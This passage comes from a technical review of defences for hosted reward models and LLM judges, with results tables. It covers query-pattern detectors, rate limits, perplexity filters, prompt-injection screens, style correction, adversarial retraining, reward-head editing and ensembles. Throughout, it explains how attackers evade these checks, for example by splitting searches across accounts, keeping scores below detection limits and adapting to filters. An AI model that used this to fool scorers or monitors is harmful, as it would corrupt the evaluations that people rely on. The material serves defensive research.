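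Harmless sources can also produce similar queries. A fixed security camera, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical pictures, and Blacklight's original settings flag many of them. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check of how the scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier replies, so successive scores are related. They measure this with the Ljung-Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on those a few steps earlier. The test needs at least 15 similar queries.

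The first 50 queries of each attack were hidden among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The results below are averages over five attacks on ImageNet.

| Detector | Attack queries caught | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight, original settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

The system detected attacks after an average of 45 queries on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. That would be too late to stop many attacks on text scorers, such as the JevAdvBench searches that succeeded in their first round of 24 queries. Queries within a round don't depend on each other's replies, so the scores would show no trend.

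### Rate limits, accounts and private versions

A rate limit has to be high enough for ordinary customers. The recruiting company that has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each role needs 6,000 queries per role. A daily limit of 6,000 would also allow three full FlipJev searches on single documents or 250 rounds of JevAdvBench. Under that limit, an average search for a universal suffix would take about six days, and one pass of TOMPA's training would take about two weeks. Rate limits therefore mainly slow the largest searches, but the attacks those searches produce can be applied to new texts without further queries.

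Searches that use few calls are harder to limit. Birur and colleagues note that sixty calls, enough for many of their successful attacks, can look like ordinary traffic when spread over a day.

Attackers can also divide a search among several accounts. The 2019 detector bans an account after about 50 similar queries. Feng and colleagues evaded it with an average of 2 accounts for Square Attack and 21 for the most demanding attack. Checking each customer's identity would make extra accounts harder to get, but it does little if the attacker needs only two. Such checks are also harder when queries come through a reseller. FlipJev reached Jev through OpenRouter, and a provider in that position may not know which of the reseller's customers sent a query.

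Comparing queries across accounts, as Blacklight does, closes this gap but creates new false alarms, because two job applicants may start from the same template and several customers may score the same public document.

Higher prices affect honest customers in the same proportion as attackers. A hundredfold increase in Jev's price would do little to deter an attacker with a valuable target, since 2,000 queries of 1,000 tokens would cost about $8 instead of 8 cents, and scoring 6,000 candidates would cost $25 instead of 25 cents.

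Making final decisions with a scorer, or a set of instructions, that outsiders cannot query looks more promising. Birur and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They took the texts they had developed against GPT-6 Luna through the Decisions API and sent them once through the chat interface. The attacker's chosen answer came back in 28.0% of these attempts, compared with 76.5% for a new search on the chat interface. Keeping the final interface private would have stopped many of the rehearsed attacks, but more than a quarter would still have worked on the first attempt. Arguments that also work on other models would be especially hard to stop this way.

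A service can also vary the scorer from call to call. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a toolkit for training AI agents in which the LLM judge uses one of several prompts, chosen at random for each call, so that the model in training cannot adapt to a particular prompt. An attacker could average scores over many calls and keep texts that do well under most of the prompts. That takes more queries, and no one appears to have measured how many more on a hosted judge.

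### Honest customers who search

All these detectors can mistake harmless users for attackers, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with image classifiers. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) observes that harmless users of language models often send similar requests, whereas only attackers sent many similar queries to image classifiers. The problem is worse for a reward model, because searching for higher scores is one of its main uses.

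Queries from TOMPA, the gibberish attack on reward models, can closely resemble those from ordinary chatbot training because the attack uses a standard training algorithm and real user prompts. A customer training a chatbot could send the same number of queries, in the same groups and with the same prompts, and receive scores that rise over time, so only the text of the responses would reveal the attack.

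Other attacks leave more distinctive traces. The table compares four signals that a provider could look for.

| Signal | Best-of-n selection | Training a model | Attack by small edits | Closest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-duplicate texts | Few, if each draft is written afresh | Some, as the model settles into a style | Almost every query | Image classifiers; 100 film reviews |
| Scores that rise over time | No | Yes | Yes | Image classifiers |
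| Scores above the normal range | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Process reward models |
| Rising scores that a private scorer does not confirm | Sometimes | When training goes too far | Yes | Laboratory reward models, but not as a detector |

No one appears to have tested any of these signals on a hosted scorer with both honest and hostile customers.

The first two signals should separate best-of-n selection from a search by small edits. Independent drafts share few long runs of words, and the order in which a customer scores them does not matter. But a writing assistant that rescores a letter after each correction produces near-duplicates with rising scores, and so does an applicant honestly improving a covering letter. Both look the same as an attack by these measures.

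An attacker can easily avoid unusually high scores. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested a rule for process reward models that rejects a score unusually high compared with those of 1,000 honest solutions. The rule detected almost none of the attacks, because their scores stayed within the honest range. It would have caught TOMPA's finished texts, which scored far above GPT-5's answers, but an attacker who knew the limit could stop below it.

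A provider can check whether a customer's texts have actually improved by occasionally scoring recent ones with a second model that no customer can query. If the public score has risen by two points over a thousand queries and the private score has not moved, the customer is probably exploiting a flaw in the public model, deliberately or not. This check fails when both models share the flaw, and the provider has to pay for the extra scoring.

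It also does not show what the customer intends. A training run that has gone too far produces the same pattern as an attack, so banning the account would punish honest customers for a weakness in the provider's model. A warning would be more suitable, since a customer training a chatbot wants to know that the scores have stopped tracking quality. An attacker would also learn from the warning, much as Feng and colleagues learned from Blacklight's rejections.

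Providers could instead ask customers to register training runs and give those runs a separate service with higher limits. Unregistered accounts could then have tighter limits on near-duplicates without disrupting training, though this depends on customers telling the truth about what they are training. Some customers may not need a hosted scorer during training. *AgentTune* recommends its LLM judge mainly for evaluation, because calling an API for every response greatly slows training for little benefit, and it offers a small local classifier for use during training. But a customer who trains such a classifier on a hosted scorer's replies must first collect thousands of scores, as an attacker does when copying the scorer.

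## Screening inputs and training sturdier scorers

An attacker who searches on a copy of the scorer, or reuses a universal suffix, may send the provider only one text. The provider then can't detect the attack from the pattern of queries, but it can screen or alter the text before scoring it, or train a scorer that is harder to mislead.

### Eight defences for an LLM judge

Li and colleagues used RobustJudge, their framework for testing LLM judges, to compare eight defences. Three of them reject suspicious answers before they reach the judge:

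- A perplexity filter uses a language model to calculate how improbable the text is and rejects it above a threshold.
- A windowed perplexity filter does the same for each block of five sentences.
- An LLM detector asks a language model whether the answer contains an attack.

The other five change the judge's input:

- Re-tokenization splits the text into different tokens than usual, which disrupts strings that depend on a particular split.
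- Delimiters mark where the answer begins and ends.
- Sandwich prompting repeats the judge's task after the answer.
- A warning tells the judge to disregard instructions inside the answer.
- StruQ puts the judge's instructions and the answer in separate labelled parts, and deletes any imitation labels from the answer.

The test used translations between English and each of Chinese, German and Yoruba, in both directions. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time (66.3% in the matching test for StruQ). The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the six directions.

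| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary use preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% ± 9.5 | 43.3% ± 23.4 |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% ± 8.5 | 40.0% ± 25.3 |
| LLM detector | 27.3% ± 10.6 | 66.7% ± 30.1 |
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% ± 3.3 | 29.7% ± 13.5 |
| Delimiters | 61.1% ± 12.0 | 93.4% ± 5.4 |
| Sandwich prompting | 63.8% ± 11.4 | 92.2% ± 5.9 |
| Warning | 61.8% ± 13.2 | 93.0% ± 5.5 |
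| StruQ | 59.8% ± 13.7 | 84.1% ± 4.0 |

For the three filters, the last column is the share of honest answers accepted. For the other five, it measures how closely the judge's scores for honest answers match its usual ones.

Every defence that stopped many attacks also disrupted honest use. Re-tokenization stopped the most but preserved less than a third of the judge's normal scoring. The LLM detector rejected one honest answer in three. Delimiters, repeated instructions and warnings had little effect on honest use, but the attacks succeeded about as often as before.

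Li and colleagues rank the defences by averaging the attack success rate and the loss in ordinary use. The LLM detector ranks first with 30.3%, but by the same formula, having no defence would score slightly better, at 29.9%. A provider that expects few attacks therefore has little reason to install any of these filters at the thresholds tested.

The standard deviations are too large for a firm ranking. With only six directions, a rough 95% interval for the LLM detector's acceptance rate is 35% to 98%. Language may explain some of this variation, since a model trained on little Yoruba will assign low probabilities to ordinary Yoruba.

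The attackers in this comparison also did not adapt to the defences. An attacker who knows about a filter can search for texts that pass it and still score highly. *FlipJev* cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero.

Rewording the judge's instructions adds less overhead than any filter. Li and colleagues started from the prompt used in Arena-Hard, replaced one component at a time, and kept the versions that best resisted one injection template. Over three templates, the average failure rate fell from 61.7% to 17.5% for Mistral-7B and from 15.4% to 3.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. It rose from 2.1% to 6.1% for OpenChat, even though they had tuned the prompt on that model. Across seven attacks, models trained for judging failed about as often as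 general-purpose models (75.5% versus 75.6%).

### Correcting for style

Yang and colleagues tested several defences against BITE, their attack that restyles answers. One, style control, is a common correction on chatbot leaderboards. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's score from features such as length, headings and bold type, then subtracts the part of the score these features explain. A second version used a non-linear regression on 18 features. A third defence had a language model rewrite every answer in a plain style before the judge scored it. The table shows how far BITE's answers scored above the originals on a 9-point scale.

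| Defence | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.19 | 2.41 |
| Style control, linear | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Style control, non-linear | 2.16 | 2.17 |
| Rewriting in a plain style | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits subtler preferences than the regressions capture. Luck may also contribute to its high scores, because the search keeps the best score it finds. Style control only adjusts that score, whereas a rewritten answer must be scored again. Scoring BITE's answers again without rewriting them would show how much luck and the subtler preferences each contribute.

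Rewriting also lowered the scores of the original answers, by 0.06 points on AlpacaEval and 0.64 on Arena-Hard. The drop matters only if it varies between answers, which could change how honest answers rank. Yang and colleagues consider rewriting unsuitable for peer review and benchmarks because it can distort good answers and remove legitimate differences in style. They applied it to finished attack texts, so an attacker who could query the judge through the rewriter might do better.

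BITE's average gain fell from 3.11 points to 1.77 when the attack was run directly against a judge that chose at random among three wordings of its prompt. This simple measure removed 43% of the gain but did not stop the attack.

Both detection methods failed against BITE. An LLM detector flagged every ordinary prompt injection but none of BITE's answers. A second model checked the judge's explanations for signs that style had influenced the score. On AlpacaEval, it flagged 79.5% of the attacked answers and 80.8% of the untouched ones.

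### Matching the screen to the attack

No single filter is likely to catch both gibberish and well-written nonsense. The table combines the few direct tests with inferences from how each attack works.

| Attack text | Most promising screen | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOMPA's random-looking gibberish | Perplexity filter | Inference |
| Long repetitive padding | Repetition check | Inference |
| Short universal suffix | Perplexity in small windows | Inference |
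| Stock prompt injections | LLM detector | Yang and colleagues caught 100% |
| BITE's style edits | Rewriting in a plain style | Tested on finished texts only |
| Flawed arguments and false claims | Checking the facts | Inference |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a 2,800-token paper has an average of 3, and so a perplexity of about 20. Adding a 20-token suffix with an average of 8 raises the perplexity of the whole text to only 21, but the perplexity of a 100-token window containing the suffix rises to 55. A windowed filter therefore works better against short suffixes, although unusual names, formulas and code can also produce improbable windows.

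Repetition lowers perplexity, because once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to the next copy. A filter that rejects only high-perplexity text would therefore accept the repetitive padding that shifted PAI-Judge's scores.

Fluent attacks are harder to detect, because recognising a flawed argument requires evaluating it, which is the same task the scorer performs. A stronger model might do this better, but running it on every input would remove much of the savings from using a cheap scorer.

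*FlipJev* tested one defence, an added instruction telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any commands in it. The instruction did not weaken the five universal suffixes that keep the full question form of the search's starting text. This is unsurprising, because none of the nine suffixes gives a command. Commands matter mainly in the developer's question, where a request for a particular answer lowered the probability of the correct answer by 8.4 percentage points. Such a request in an email changed it by less than 0.3 points.

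The suffixes were also fragile when edited. They flipped 43% of unseen documents, but no version with words removed or reordered flipped more than 4%. Paraphrasing each document before scoring might therefore disable most existing suffixes. *FlipJev* does not report testing this, and an attacker could search for new suffixes that survive paraphrasing.

### Training on successful attacks

Screening leaves the scorer's mistakes in place. Bukharin and colleagues tried to remove them by training reward models on the output of Adv-RM, their attack that looks for answers one reward model likes and another rates as terrible. Each round works as follows:

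1. They attack the current reward model and keep responses that score above average but on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
2. They pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the ordinary response as chosen and the attack as rejected.
3. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. They attack the new model.

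After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with small losses on ordinary chat and safety and larger gains on difficult chat and reasoning. A chatbot trained against the repaired model also kept improving for two to three times as many steps before its quality declined. The main drawback was computing time, which tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

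The method needs no human raters to label the data because it assumes that a response is bad if the scorers strongly disagree about it. Flaws that the scorers share therefore remain. Training with more than about 1,000 attack pairs led to worse chatbots, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

Bukharin and colleagues ran a new attack on each repaired model, but only with their own method, Adv-RM. They also repaired 8-billion-parameter models trained for the experiment, not the three leading reward models they had defeated with Adv-RM.

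### Training on small edits

Tamber and colleagues tested their repaired models against a wider range of attacks. During training, they made a slightly altered copy x′ of each response x and added a penalty proportional to

max(0, r(x′) − r(x))²

The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score. An increase from 2.0 to 2.3, for example, gives a penalty of 0.09 before weighting. The alterations were random edits to characters and words, replacements chosen with gradients, and inserted sentences. Another method slightly changed the model's internal representations of the tokens in the direction that most increased the training error.

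Tamber and colleagues then ran new searches against a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained with all four methods. The figures in brackets are again average step counts.

| Attack | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rudimentary edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| HotFlip, using gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| MLM word swaps | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted sentence, no search | 2.3% | 0.03% |

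Average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. But an attacker who keeps trying word swaps still succeeds almost every time, after scoring about 21,000 texts instead of 12,000. None of the four training methods used these swaps.

Protection against one kind of attack often failed to carry over to another. Tamber and colleagues trained a reranker, which orders search results by relevance, only on rudimentary edits, and inserted sentences then fooled it slightly more often than before (23.0% of the time, up from 21.1%). Protection carried over better in reward models, where training on inserted sentences alone cut the success rate of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 85.0%.

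Training with the repaired 8-billion-parameter reward model also produced slightly better chatbots. In one comparison, an LLM judge chose the answers of a chatbot trained with the repaired model 46.1% of the time, and those of a chatbot trained with the original model 39.9% of the time. The difference is statistically significant, but the judge may be biased toward certain styles.

### Editing the reward head

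Liu and colleagues repair a reward model without retraining it. The last step of a scalar reward model multiplies its internal description of the text, a list of numbers h, by a fixed list of weights w, called the reward head, and adds up the results to get the score. HARVE changes only w:

1. It takes pairs in which the model scores a flawed answer above a sound one.
2. For each type of flaw, it averages the difference in h between the flawed and sound answers. This gives a direction along which the model's mistakes lie.
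3. It finds the part of w that lies in the space spanned by these directions, Pw.
4. It replaces w with w − αPw.

With α = 1, the edit removes that part completely. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 2.5, which reverse its sign. For example, if w is (2, 1), the harmful direction is (1, 0) and α is 1.25, the new weights are (−0.5, 1), so a flaw that used to add 2 points now subtracts half a point.

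HARVE increased how often eight reward models scored the sound answer in a pair higher. On the flaws it targeted, the average gain was 24 points according to the paper's detailed results, or 21 according to its text. Fine-tuning on the same examples, mixed with five times as many general ones, gained about 7 points. On flaws HARVE did not target, the average gain was 1 point, but three of the models got slightly worse.

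How much the edit reduces ordinary accuracy is unclear. Liu and colleagues checked this on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is the more elaborate one. Average accuracy there rose by 5 points, but an edit that weakens a preference for elaborate writing should help on this test. They also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. Even so, one model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

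The HARVE evaluation included no adaptive attack on the edited models and no chatbot trained against them. HARVE leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so a new search might find other directions that raise the score. The method is still attractive for a provider that discovers a specific trick and wants a quick repair, because it needs few examples and does not slow the model down.

### Combining several scorers

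An ensemble scores each text with several reward models. Suppose three models give a bad answer 3.0, 2.8 and −1.0, and a good answer 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. The averages are 1.6 and 1.5, so the bad answer ranks higher. If the service subtracts the standard deviation from each average, the scores become −0.2 and 1.4, and the good answer ranks higher.

This penalty works only if disagreement indicates poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and quality among Adv-RM's attack texts, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. The penalty should therefore help against strange texts but add noise to the ranking of ordinary ones.

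Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. In their own experiments with real preference data, training a chatbot against a reward model repaired with Adv-RM was more stable than training against either kind of ensemble. However, chatbot training is a weak form of adaptive search, and they did not run Adv-RM against an ensemble. An attacker who sees an ensemble's combined score can use it to guide a search, as with any other score. An ensemble also multiplies the computation for each query by the number of models.

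Ensembles should help most when their members have different weaknesses. Adv-RM's attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the leading reward models, but this is limited evidence for ensembles because the method deliberately chooses texts that a second model scores low. The flawed arguments in JevAdvBench misled many decision models at once, and an ensemble of similar models would probably accept them too.

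With a typed decision model, a cheaper variant is to ask each question in both yes/no and list form and send disagreements to a person. The *FlipJev* suffixes rarely worked on both forms, so this check could expose them. However, the search targeted one form and used the other only to break ties, so an attacker who expected the check could search for suffixes that work on both.

### Checking facts and running code

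A provider can avoid some of these problems by checking the answer itself instead of judging how it reads. Li and colleagues recommend checking facts, running code and using symbolic verification, in which software applies formal rules to check mathematics or logic. They did not test any of these methods, so the gain and any loss in accuracy are unknown.

Their results by task indirectly support this. Across three attacks and four judges, the judges failed to choose the sound answer an average of 69.6% of the time for text summaries and 61.7% for generated code, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Clear standards of correctness seem to help, though not every judge benefits. On mathematics, the failure rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

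The "master keys" that fooled the judges in the study by Zhao and colleagues contain no answers, so software that compares a final number with the correct one would reject them all. Scoring a program by running tests on it keeps its comments and tone from affecting the score. The attacker then has to find gaps in the tests, for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases. Hidden and varied tests make this harder.

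External records can expose false claims in the same way. A database search can show that BITE's invented book does not exist, and an access log can show that no administrator approved a transfer. The application has to get this evidence from a source the attacker cannot edit. No such record exists for an essay's clarity or a covering letter's persuasiveness, so the service still has to rely on a learned scorer or a person.
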